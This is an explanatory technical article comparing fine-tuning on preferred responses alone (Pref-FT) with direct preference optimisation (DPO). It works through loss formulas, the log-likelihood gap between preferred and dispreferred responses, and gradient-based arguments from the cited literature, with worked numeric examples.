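# Fine-tuning on preferred responses alone (Pref-FT) compared with direct preference optimisation (DPO)

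## What are Pref-FT and DPO, and what is the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. By this stage the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and its developers have usually also trained it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, in a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In preference fine-tuning, the developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have a person or another model pick the better response in each pair, and train the model on these choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

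Fine-tuning on preferred responses alone (Pref-FT) is the simplest way to use this data. It discards the dispreferred response in each pair and trains the model to imitate the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, keeps both responses and trains the model to favour the preferred one over the other more strongly than it did before training. Both methods use a fixed dataset, and neither needs a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, so comparing them is a fairly direct way to find out what the dispreferred response contributes.

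### A preference pair and its likelihoods

Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (w for "winning") and a dispreferred response y_l (l for "losing"). For example, a user might ask for help with their handwriting. One response sets out a week of exercises, and the other recommends practice in general terms. If a judge picks the first, it becomes y_w and the other becomes y_l.

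Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used a typical method to produce such records for *AlpacaFarm*, a toolkit for testing preference-training methods. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 10,000 demonstrations. They then sampled pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model on another 10,000 instructions and collected judgements on the pairs, some from people and some from simulated annotators.

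To see what training does to a pair, one needs a number for how likely the model is to produce each response. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response, in the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, is the product of these per-token probabilities. The product is tiny for any response of ordinary length, so researchers take its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

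log π(y|x) = Σ_t log π(token t | x, tokens before t)

Here π is the model, and the result is the log-likelihood of the response, measured in nats. A 40-token response with a log-likelihood of −50 has a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻²², but this averages −1.25 nats per token, or a typical per-token probability of about 29%.

No term in the sum can be greater than zero, so longer responses tend to have lower log-likelihoods whatever their quality. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found that preference labels are usually biased towards much longer responses. So a preferred response may well start out less likely than the dispreferred one.

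DPO compares the model being trained with a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model that training starts from. In the usual pipeline, π_ref is the SFT model that generated the responses.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A label records which response won and says nothing about the size of the win. To get from labels to something a model can optimise, most work in this area relies on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

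P(y_1 beats y_2) = exp(r(x, y_1)) / (exp(r(x, y_1)) + exp(r(x, y_2))) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. The model therefore allows for judges who sometimes pick the worse response or disagree with each other. Dubois and colleagues found that their human annotators agreed with one another only 66% of the time. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, which makes DPO possible.

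### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For one pair, the Pref-FT loss is

L_Pref-FT = −log π(y_w|x)

The Pref-FT loss is the ordinary SFT loss with the preferred response as the demonstration. It falls whenever the model assigns more probability to that response. The loss doesn't include the dispreferred response y_l or the reference model, so any change in the probability of y_l during Pref-FT is a side effect.

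The DPO loss is longer:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

Each of the two log-ratios measures how far training has moved the likelihood of one response from its value under the reference model. Multiplied by the setting β, the log-ratio is the response's implicit reward, which is positive if the response has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. The DPO loss uses these implicit rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the hidden ones, and it is low when they give the judge's actual choice a high probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one, whether the preferred response rose, the dispreferred one fell, or both moved in the same direction by different amounts.

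The formula comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. The second step maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The exact solution is π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), which scales the reference model's probability for a response up or down according to the reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. This solution is hard to use directly because computing Z(x) requires a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead, which gives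 r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference between the two responses' rewards. The probability of a label can then be written in terms of the language model itself, and minimising the DPO loss means choosing the model that makes the observed labels most probable.

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this rewriting loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every response some probability, the implicit reward can match any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, and such a shift affects neither the preferences nor the best model. However, the guarantee applies only to the ideal solution. Tajwar and colleagues point out that reaching it would take full coverage of the possible responses and unlimited computation, so in practice the choice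 of loss still affects the resulting model.

### The gap

The gap between the two responses of a pair is the difference between their log-likelihoods:

gap = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)

At a gap of 0, the model is equally likely to produce either response. At +1, the preferred response is about 2.7 times as likely as the dispreferred one, and at −5, the dispreferred response is about 148 times as likely as the preferred one. Tajwar and colleagues call this gap the "log probability margin" and track it during training.

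The gap is also what the DPO loss works on. Collecting the terms of the formula by model, where the original groups them by response, gives

DPO margin = β × (current gap − reference gap)

and the loss is −log σ(DPO margin). The code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes the loss in exactly this form. The word "margin" thus has two uses in this literature, one for the raw gap and one for β times its widening since the start. For a fixed set of pairs and a fixed reference model, the two differ only by a constant and a scale factor, so they agree on which of two trained models has the wider average gap.

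Suppose the reference model assigns log-likelihoods of −50 to the preferred response and −45 to the dispreferred one, a gap of −5. After some training, the log-likelihoods are −48 and −47, so the gap has moved 4 nats in the preferred response's favour, to −1. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are +0.2 for the preferred response and −0.2 for the dispreferred one, so the DPO margin is 0.4. The Bradley-Terry probability of the judge's choice is σ(0.4), about 60%, and the DPO loss is 0.513. The DPO loss started at ln 2, about 0.693, as it always does when the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model. The Pref-FT loss fell from 50 to 48.

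The table adds two invented outcomes for the same pair, which pull the losses apart.

| State of the model | Log-likelihood of preferred | Log-likelihood of dispreferred | Gap | DPO margin | Pref-FT loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −50 | −45 | −5 | 0 | 50 | 0.693 |
| After training | −48 | −47 | −1 | 0.4 | 48 | 0.513 |
| Both responses rise by 4 | −46 | −41 | −5 | 0 | 46 | 0.693 |
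| Both fall, the dispreferred one further | −52 | −51 | −1 | 0.4 | 52 | 0.513 |

The third row has the lowest Pref-FT loss of the four, even though the dispreferred response is still more likely than the preferred one, by exactly the same margin as before training. The DPO loss is the same in the second and fourth rows, even though the preferred response in the fourth has become less likely than it was before training.

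In the second row, the model now ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward, but it is still 2.7 times as likely to produce the dispreferred response as the preferred one. A positive DPO margin means that the model's gap for that pair is larger than the reference model's. The gap can still be negative if the reference model's gap was negative enough.

The setting β determines how far the gap must widen to lower the loss by a given amount. The Bradley-Terry probability reaches 88% when the margin reaches 2. With β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the gap must widen by 20 nats to reach that margin. With β = 0.5, which they used for summarising Reddit posts, 4 nats are enough. With a smaller β, the gap must therefore widen further before the loss levels off, and the model can end up further from the reference model.

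### Methods with and without a negative gradient

Pref-FT and DPO each belong to a larger family, and Tajwar and colleagues draw the line between the families by asking whether a method has a "negative gradient". The gradient is the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters, and its negative part is whatever pushes the likelihood of some response down. Pref-FT has no such part. Its closest relatives don't either:

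- Offline best-of-N takes N stored responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward function, and applies the loss −log π to the top scorer. With two responses and a reward that agrees with the label, it is identical to Pref-FT.
- Offline reward-weighted regression trains on all the stored responses but multiplies each one's loss by exp(r/λ), where λ is a temperature setting. An exponential is never negative, so even the worst response gets a push upwards, only a weaker one.

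DPO has a negative gradient because log π(y_l|x) enters its loss with the opposite sign from log π(y_w|x). The same goes for IPO (identity preference optimisation), a close relative that replaces the logistic curve with a squared error:

L_IPO = ( (current gap − reference gap) − 1/(2τ) )²

The setting τ fixes a target for how much the gap should widen. Tajwar and colleagues used τ = 0.05 in their small-scale experiments, which puts the target at 10 nats. On the pair worked through above, the IPO loss would fall from 100 to 36 as the gap widened by 4 nats. The DPO loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap widens, while the IPO loss rises again once the widening passes the target.

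Both DPO and IPO are contrastive, meaning that they compare the two responses in a pair. PPO and REINFORCE, two reinforcement-learning algorithms, are not contrastive in this sense but still have a negative gradient. They score fresh samples from the model with a reward model and normalise the scores within each batch. A sample that scores below the average gets a negative weight, so training lowers its likelihood. Binary reward conditioning, one of the baselines of Dubois and colleagues, learns from dispreferred responses without a negative gradient. The model trains on both responses of every pair, each behind a marker for "preferred" or "not preferred", and receives the "preferred" marker at test time. This training also raises the likelihood of y_l when it follows the "not preferred" marker.

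The classification by Tajwar and colleagues also covers whether a method draws new responses from the model as training goes on:

| Method | What it trains on | New samples during training | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-FT | Preferred response of each pair | No | No |
| Offline best-of-N | Top scorer among stored responses | No | No |
| Offline reward-weighted regression | Stored responses, weighted by reward | No | No |
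| Online versions of the previous two | The same, with responses from the current model | Yes | No |
| DPO, IPO | Both responses of each pair | No | Yes |
| PPO, REINFORCE | Samples scored relative to their batch | Yes | Yes |

Pref-FT and DPO are classified the same way on sampling, but only DPO uses a negative gradient, so they are useful to compare. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the negative gradient, because DPO also uses a reference model and β, which Pref-FT lacks.

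Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, divide the field in much the same way. They describe contrastive learning as raising the probability of the more preferred outputs while lowering that of the less preferred ones. This correctly describes what the terms in the loss push towards, but it is too strong as a prediction of what happens to the two likelihoods, because the DPO loss constrains only their difference, as the fourth row of the worked example shows.

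### Names and starting points

The Pref-FT baseline goes by several names. Dubois and colleagues call it Binary FeedME, which they adapted from OpenAI's earlier FeedME method. FeedME fine-tunes a model on those of its own outputs that human labellers rated 7 out of 7. AlpacaFarm's data contained choices between two responses and no ratings, so Binary FeedME keeps whichever response the judge chose. Rafailov and colleagues call their version Preferred-FT. Tajwar and colleagues use the short form "Pref-FT", credit the method to AlpacaFarm, and put it in the same row of their classification as Binary FeedMe (their spelling).

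Fine-tuning on preferred responses does not always start from the same kind of model. In AlpacaFarm, Binary FeedME always starts from a model that has already had SFT on demonstrations. Rafailov and colleagues did the same in their experiments on film-review sentiment and summarisation. For dialogue they had no suitable SFT model, because the dataset, Anthropic's 170,000 helpful-and-harmless conversations, contains responses from a language model whose identity they did not know. They therefore applied Preferred-FT directly to Pythia-2.8B, a pre-trained model. As a result, "Preferred-FT" refers to a second round of supervised training in the sentiment and summarisation experiments, but to the first round in the dialogue experiment.

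Pref-FT also provided the reference model for DPO in the dialogue experiment. DPO requires a reference model under which the responses in the dataset are reasonably likely, ideally the model that wrote them. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a substitute on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch between the missing model and the reference model that DPO uses. For dialogue, they ran Pref-FT first and then started DPO from the resulting model, so comparing the two methods in that experiment measures what DPO adds after Pref-FT. The reference gap in the DPO margin is then the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses under the Pref-FT model.

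## What does training only on preferred responses do to the gap?

Pref-FT usually makes preferred and dispreferred responses more likely by similar amounts, so the gap between them changes little. Tajwar and colleagues observed this on pairs held out from training, where they found that the gap "largely converges to 0". Pref-FT raised the likelihood of the dispreferred responses even though only the preferred ones appear in its loss.

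### The measured curves

Tajwar and colleagues ran two full-scale experiments with models from 2023. In one, Pythia-1.4B generated two responses to each AlpacaFarm instruction, and a reward model used in place of human judges picked the better one. In the other, Mistral-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from stronger models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This Mistral model had already been through SFT on GPT-3.5 responses from another dataset, UltraChat. Tajwar and colleagues also tracked the gap in two synthetic tasks that reward short responses.

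The results appear in plots without tables, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size. One set of plots shows the raw gap, which doesn't show how far the gap moved unless we know where it started. A gap that went from −5 to 0, for example, would have widened by 5 nats. The other set is more useful here because it shows implicit rewards, which measure each response's change from the reference model. Under Pref-FT, the implicit rewards of both responses rose in both full-scale experiments. DPO ended with a larger gap than Pref-FT each time.

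Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) independently made the same observation in *ORPO*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pre-trained model from Meta, on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and logged the log-probabilities of both responses for each training batch. Their plot, like the previous result, shows both log-probabilities rising together, with the dispreferred responses sometimes becoming more likely than the preferred ones. These were training pairs, but if the run made a single pass over the data, as the SFT runs in the paper's main experiments did, the model had not yet trained on a pair when its log-probabilities were logged, so the measurement would be close to a held-out one.

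Hong and colleagues then trained the same model on the same data with an added penalty on the dispreferred responses. The likelihood of the preferred responses rose about as much as it had without the penalty, while the likelihood of the dispreferred ones fell.

### One training step

Hong and colleagues attribute the joint rise in probability to the lack of any penalty on rejected responses in the SFT loss. This explains why nothing stops the rejected response's probability from rising, but not why it rises. Explaining the rise requires looking at how training on one response changes the probability of another.

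Let g_w be the gradient of log π(y_w|x), a list with one number per model parameter that gives how quickly the log-likelihood rises as that parameter increases. Let g_l be the same for the dispreferred response. A Pref-FT step on this pair adds η·g_w to the parameters, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, it changes the log-likelihood of any response by about η times the dot product of g_w with that response's own gradient. This gives

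change in log π(y_w|x) ≈ η ‖g_w‖²

change in log π(y_l|x) ≈ η (g_w · g_l)

change in gap ≈ η (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

where ‖g_w‖² is the squared length of g_w. Tajwar and colleagues derive a more general version for updates that may also push the dispreferred response down, and the last line is their formula with that push set to zero.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the log-probability gradients are g_w = (1, 0) for the preferred response and g_l = (0.8, 0.6) for the dispreferred one, and the learning rate η is 1. The preferred response gains 1 × 1 = 1 nat, and the dispreferred response gains 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 nats. The gap widens by only 0.2 nats because four fifths of the improvement carries over to the dispreferred response.

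A large overlap is plausible for real pairs. Two answers to a question about handwriting, for example, will both mention pens, letters and practice. They will probably both be in English, address the user directly and perhaps use a numbered list. A parameter change that makes one more likely will usually make the other more likely too. Tajwar and colleagues did not measure g_w · g_l, so the evidence for the overlap is indirect and comes mainly from the rising curves.

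Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied this carry-over by tracing how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. According to seminar slides from the Chinese Academy of Sciences titled *Learning dynamics*, they found that the model being trained treated all responses written by ChatGPT as very similar, however much they differed in meaning. The slides suggest that the phrases a language model uses most may act as a fingerprint. If so, two responses from the same model would overlap even when one is clearly better than the other.

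*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits the influence of one example on another into three factors. The first is how similarly the network represents the two examples. The second is the prediction gap on the training example, or how far the model's current predictions are from the correct tokens. The third accounts for the fact that probabilities must add up to one. Under Pref-FT, the prediction gap is large for whatever the model has not yet learned about the preferred responses. At the start of training, much of this may be general, such as how an assistant opens its reply or how long the reply is, and dispreferred responses share these features.

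The formulas above describe a single small step, but a training run takes many. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, Ren and Sutherland also found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. This gives some support for applying the one-step formulas to a longer run, at least as a guide to which responses will move together.

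### Why the gap stays small on new pairs

On a held-out pair, the push comes from the preferred responses to other prompts. Write ḡ_w and ḡ_l for the averages of g_w and g_l over a large dataset. If the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, a step on the whole dataset changes the average held-out gap by about

η (‖ḡ_w‖² − ḡ_w · ḡ_l)

This has the same form as before, but the gradients are now averaged, so details that matter for only one response, such as a particular name or turn of phrase, largely cancel out. The features that preferred responses have in common remain, and dispreferred responses have most of these too.

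Suppose the first coordinate of each average gradient represents what preferred and dispreferred responses share, and the second represents what consistently separates them, with ḡ_w = (1, 0.2) and ḡ_l = (1, −0.2). With η = 1 again, a step raises the average log-likelihood of preferred responses by 1.04 nats and that of dispreferred responses by 0.96, so the gap widens by 0.08. Without the shared part, the gradients are (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2). The preferred average then rises by 0.04 nats and the dispreferred average falls by 0.04, so the gap still widens by 0.08. In this simplified case, the shared part raises both log-likelihoods equally, and only the consistent difference between preferred and dispreferred responses changes the gap.

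The size of the shared part depends on where the responses came from. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so the gradients of their log-likelihoods average to zero when each response is weighted by its probability under the current model, a fact Tajwar and colleagues use in one of their proofs. If both responses in every pair are fresh samples from the model, the shared part is therefore zero at the start of training, as in the second version of the example. The overlap between two particular responses can still be large, but other pairs have negative overlap, so the average is zero.

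When the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses rise together, it is therefore a sign that the responses differ from what the model would have written. This fits Hong and colleagues' pilot experiment, in which a pre-trained model had to learn the style of an unfamiliar dialogue dataset, and the UltraFeedback experiment, in which Mistral-7B trained on other models' responses.

The AlpacaFarm curves are harder to explain because the reference model generated the responses. No model can assign samples from π_ref a higher average log-likelihood than π_ref does. If the responses had been exact samples, their average log-likelihood on new prompts could only have fallen as training moved the model away from π_ref. Tajwar and colleagues saw both curves rise, so the responses were probably not exact samples. A lower sampling temperature or a slightly different version of the model could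 account for this.

*Beyond Distribution Matching*, a 2026 paper on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reports a similar result for single tokens, using a simplified model in which training can adjust the score of every possible next token independently. For two incorrect next tokens, i and j, the SFT loss changes the log of the probability ratio p_i/p_j at the rate −(p_i − p_j), so the ratio moves towards 1. If the model gives them probabilities of 30% and 10%, the ratio falls from 3 towards 1, but token j never becomes more likely than token i.

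The two responses in a held-out pair may begin with the same words and then diverge, while the training data in similar contexts continues with some third word. Training would then weaken any preference the model had between the two continuations, whether or not that preference agreed with the judge's. Real networks share parameters across contexts, so this is only a rough guide to the behaviour of whole responses.

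### When Pref-FT does widen the gap

Under the one-step formula, the gap can widen much more when the two responses have little in common. If g_w · g_l is zero, training on the preferred response leaves the dispreferred one's log-probability unchanged, so the gap widens by the preferred response's full gain. If it is negative, the dispreferred response's log-probability falls. For example, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (−0.2, 0.9), the preferred response gains 1 nat, the dispreferred one loses 0.2, and the gap widens by 1.2. Tajwar and colleagues prove that a model always has some possible dispreferred response for which the dot product is zero or negative.

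A difference in quality does not seem enough to produce this effect. Tajwar and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's responses as more distinct in meaning than AlpacaFarm's, since a pair may contain one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. Pref-FT still raised the likelihood of both responses. Pairing a refusal with a full answer might be more likely to produce the effect, because the two share so little wording, but none of these experiments tests such pairs separately.

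Differences in length can also change the gap, even if the model learns nothing about quality. If Pref-FT raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.05 nats, a preferred response of 200 tokens gains 10 nats and a dispreferred response of 150 tokens gains 7.5, so the gap widens by 2.5. If the lengths are swapped, the gap narrows by 2.5. Dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens, as Hong and colleagues do in their definition, removes this effect.

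The gap widens most clearly on pairs that the model has trained on repeatedly. In the one-step formula, the term ‖g_w‖² includes everything specific to the preferred response in that pair, which would average out over new pairs. A model that sees the same preferred response several times can learn its exact wording, which does little to raise the probability of the dispreferred response.

In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) followed this process in three small coding models: DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and the 0.5B and 1.5B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. They trained the models for several passes over 2,500 preference pairs about the correctness and efficiency of code. Every 100 updates, they measured the average log-probabilities of the responses to 500 of the training prompts. SFT on the preferred responses steadily raised their likelihood, and Yin and colleagues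 report that the model's confidence in all the other responses fell. The gap on these pairs therefore widened, even though the loss had no negative gradient.

Yin and colleagues attribute the fall to the requirement that the probabilities of all responses add up to one. This can't be the whole explanation, because some other responses could still become more likely. The amounts are also tiny at first. Raising a response's log-likelihood from −50 to −40 takes only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of probability from all other responses combined. The constraint matters more at individual tokens. Where the two responses share an opening and then diverge, the SFT loss directly favours the preferred response's next token over the dispreferred one's. As the model memorises the preferred response, the probability of that token approaches 1, leaving almost none for the alternative.

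Ren and Sutherland's earlier experiment, which Yin and colleagues set out to check on code, suggests how both patterns can occur. Ren and Sutherland also took their 500 test prompts from the training set. According to the *Learning dynamics* slides, the likelihood of the preferred response rose throughout SFT, while that of the other responses rose slightly at first and then gradually fell. A likely reason is that the model first learns the features the responses share, which makes all similar responses more likely. Once it predicts those features well, most of what remains to learn is the exact wording of the training responses.

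The results from Yin and colleagues and from Tajwar and colleagues are compatible, because one concerns training pairs and the other held-out pairs. The experiments also differ in their models and subject matter, so they don't show how much of the contrast comes from memorisation. A direct test would track both kinds of pair in the same Pref-FT run. If memorisation is the main cause, the gap should keep widening on the training pairs after it levels off on the held-out ones.

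## Why does a contrastive loss widen the gap more?

Pref-FT does little to widen the gap because most of each training step reinforces features that both responses share. DPO subtracts the dispreferred response's gradient from the preferred one's before taking a step. This cancels much of the gradient from shared features, so the step acts mainly on the features that differ.

### The DPO gradient

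Rafailov and colleagues differentiated the DPO loss to find out what an update does. For a single pair, a step of gradient descent adds

η · β · σ(−DPO margin) · (g_w − g_l)

to the model's parameters, where η is the learning rate and g_w and g_l are again the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. The term g_w pushes the preferred response up, and −g_l pushes the dispreferred response down. The factor σ(−DPO margin) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the pair counts. It equals one minus the Bradley-Terry probability that the implicit rewards give to the judge's choice, so it is large when the implicit rewards order the pair wrongly.

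All margins are 0 at the start of training, so every pair begins with a weight of 1/2, whatever its reference gap. A margin of 0.4, as in the first section's worked example, lowers the weight to 0.40, and a margin of 2 lowers it to 0.12. If training on other pairs pushes a pair's margin down to −2, its weight rises to 0.88.

The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight, so for any one pair it changes the size of the step but not its direction.

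### One step on one pair

Write c for β · σ(−DPO margin). By the same small-step approximation as for Pref-FT, a DPO step on a pair gives

change in log π(y_w|x) ≈ ηc (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

change in log π(y_l|x) ≈ ηc (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

change in gap ≈ ηc (‖g_w‖² − 2 g_w · g_l + ‖g_l‖²) = ηc ‖g_w − g_l‖²

A squared length is never negative, so a small enough DPO step on a pair never narrows that pair's own gap. A Pref-FT step can. For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (1.5, 0.5), a Pref-FT step with η = 1 raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 nat and that of the dispreferred response by 1.5 nats, so the gap narrows by 0.5 nats.

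*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses the DPO step in the same way. It introduces the term "gradient entanglement" for the effect of g_w · g_l, which makes the change in each response's likelihood depend on the other response's gradient. Entanglement can move both likelihoods in the same direction, but it can't make the change in the gap negative.

The table uses the same pair as the previous section, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (0.8, 0.6). Here, η and c are both 1, so both methods give the preferred response's gradient the same weight.

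| | Pref-FT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the two parameters | (1, 0) | (0.2, −0.6) |
| Change in log-likelihood of preferred | +1 | +0.2 |
| Change in log-likelihood of dispreferred | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Change in gap | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Distance moved | 1 | 0.63 |
| Change in gap per unit of distance | 0.2 | 0.63 |

DPO widens the gap twice as much while moving the parameters a shorter distance. The last row is the fairer comparison, because the distance covered in a real run depends on settings largely unrelated to the choice of loss. With β = 0.1, for example, c starts at only 0.05, so DPO's steps would be very short under plain gradient descent. But Tajwar and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients, so a constant factor such as β has almost no effect on the step length.

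DPO widens the gap more per unit of distance because it steps along g_w − g_l, which is the gradient of the gap. A gradient points in the direction of fastest increase, so no other small step of the same length can widen this pair's gap more. A Pref-FT step points along g_w, so it matches DPO only if g_w points the same way as g_w − g_l.

The more alike the responses are, the larger DPO's relative advantage becomes. If both gradients have length 1, the change in the gap per unit of distance depends only on their overlap, g_w · g_l:

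| Overlap | Pref-FT | DPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |

Both methods find similar responses harder to separate, but Pref-FT's progress falls off much faster.

The cancellation is easiest to see in a simplified model from *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026). In this model, the log-ratio of the trained model to the reference model is a sum of fixed features of the response, each multiplied by a coefficient that training adjusts, minus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels between the two responses, so the DPO update is in the direction of the difference between their features. If both responses are in English, a feature that records the language has the same value in both, and a step on the pair doesn't change its coefficient. The gap is also exactly linear in the coefficients, so the formula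 for its change holds for steps of any size.

### What Lemma 6.2 proves

Tajwar and colleagues formalise the argument in their Lemma 6.2. They consider any update of the form c₁ g_w − c₂ g_l, averaged over a dataset, where c₁ and c₂ are non-negative and may vary from pair to pair. The two coefficients are equal in DPO, and c₂ is zero in Pref-FT. According to the lemma, for any model at any point in training, there is a dataset of preferred and dispreferred responses for which the update with c₂ > 0 leaves the average gap at least as wide as the update with c₂ = 0.

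This is weaker than it may sound. It guarantees that a suitable dispreferred response exists, and a real dataset may pair the preferred response with an unsuitable one. To see which responses are suitable, take the change in the gap under the general update,

η (c₁ ‖g_w‖² + c₂ ‖g_l‖² − (c₁ + c₂) g_w · g_l)

and subtract its value at c₂ = 0. What remains is the extra widening due to the negative term:

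η c₂ (‖g_l‖² − g_l · g_w)

The paper's appendix has c₁ in front of ‖g_l‖², which does not follow from the line above it. The conclusion still holds after correcting this, and the proof becomes simpler. If the extra widening were negative for every possible y_l, then ‖g_l‖² would be smaller than g_l · g_w for every y_l, whatever the value of c₂. The average of g_l over responses drawn from the model is zero, so the average of g_l · g_w is also zero, and the average of ‖g_l‖² would have to be negative. A squared length cannot be negative, so at least one y_l gives an extra widening of zero or more.

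An individual pair can still fail the condition. With g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (0.5, 0.1), ‖g_l‖² is 0.26 and g_l · g_w is 0.5, so the negative term reduces the widening by 0.24 nats when η and c₂ are 1. Pref-FT widens the gap by 0.5 nats and DPO by only 0.26. The negative term halves the step's first coordinate, which makes the step shorter. Per unit of distance, DPO still widens the gap slightly more, by 0.51 nats against 0.50.

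In pairs of this kind, the dispreferred response must have a short gradient that points in roughly the same direction as the preferred response's gradient. A response that the model already predicts with near certainty, such as a stock reply, could have a short gradient because training on it would change little. Tajwar and colleagues don't measure how common such pairs are.

A second limit of the lemma is that its proof assumes the two runs have the same gradients as each other at every step, even though their parameters differ after the first. The argument therefore holds for one step from a shared starting point, but is only suggestive for a whole run.

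A second part of the lemma shows that if g_w · g_l is zero or negative on average throughout training, the negative term also makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely than they would be without it. The pair in the first table doesn't meet this condition because its overlap is 0.8. Its preferred response gains 0.2 nats under DPO, compared with 1 under Pref-FT.

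### Steps on other pairs

The guarantee that a DPO step never narrows a gap applies only to the pair in that step. If d is the difference g_w − g_l for one pair and d′ is the same difference for another, a step on the second pair changes the first pair's gap by ηc′ (d · d′), where c′ is the second pair's value of c. This change can be negative.

In the running example, d = (0.2, −0.6). Suppose the second pair has d′ = (0.1, 0.5), perhaps because the judge preferred a brief answer in one pair and a detailed answer in the other. The dot product is −0.28, so a step on the second pair with η = c′ = 1 reduces the first pair's margin by 0.28 nats, reversing most of its earlier 0.4-nat gain. Gradient descent lowers the average loss over the dataset, but the margins of some pairs may fall during training. The DPO weight partly offsets this, because a pair whose margin has fallen gets a larger weight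 the next time it comes up.

Ren observed a similar conflict in image classifiers. He describes two forces on the prediction for a difficult training example, one pulling it towards the predictions for similar inputs and the other towards the example's own label. The prediction zigzags as the balance between them changes. These classifiers were trained without preference pairs, but the cause is the same. Examples share parameters, so a training step on one also changes the predictions for others.

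On held-out pairs, all of the widening has to come from steps on other pairs. At the start of training every weight is 1/2, so a DPO step on a whole dataset follows the average difference, ḡ_w − ḡ_l. If the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, their average gap widens by

ηc ‖ḡ_w − ḡ_l‖²

This is again never negative, so conflicts between pairs can slow the average widening but can't reverse it at this stage. Later, the weights differ between pairs, so the result is only approximate.

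In the earlier example, the averages were ḡ_w = (1, 0.2) and ḡ_l = (1, −0.2), where the first coordinate stood for everything the responses share. With η = c = 1, DPO's step is (0, 0.4), which doesn't change the shared coordinate. DPO widens the held-out gap by 0.16 nats over a distance of 0.4, while Pref-FT widens it by 0.08 nats over a distance of 1.02, so DPO widens the gap about five times as much per unit of distance.

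This advantage depends on the shared part, which is zero at the start of training if both responses are fresh samples from the model. In that case ḡ_l is exactly −ḡ_w, and the average DPO step points in the same direction as the average Pref-FT step. DPO still has an advantage, though a smaller one, because it learns from both responses in each pair, while Pref-FT learns from one. The average signal doubles, but the random variation from two independent samples grows by a factor of only about 1.4. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that a less noisy learning signal may be the right way to formalise the benefit of the negative gradient, and leave the proof to future work.

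### The measured gap

Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with Pref-FT on two synthetic tasks that reward short responses. DPO ended with a larger held-out gap in both, as it did in their full-scale experiments. In the Min Length task, the responses have roughly the same lengths as the reference model's. In Skew Length, 95% of the responses are cut to a length drawn from an exponential distribution, so most are much shorter than the reference model's.

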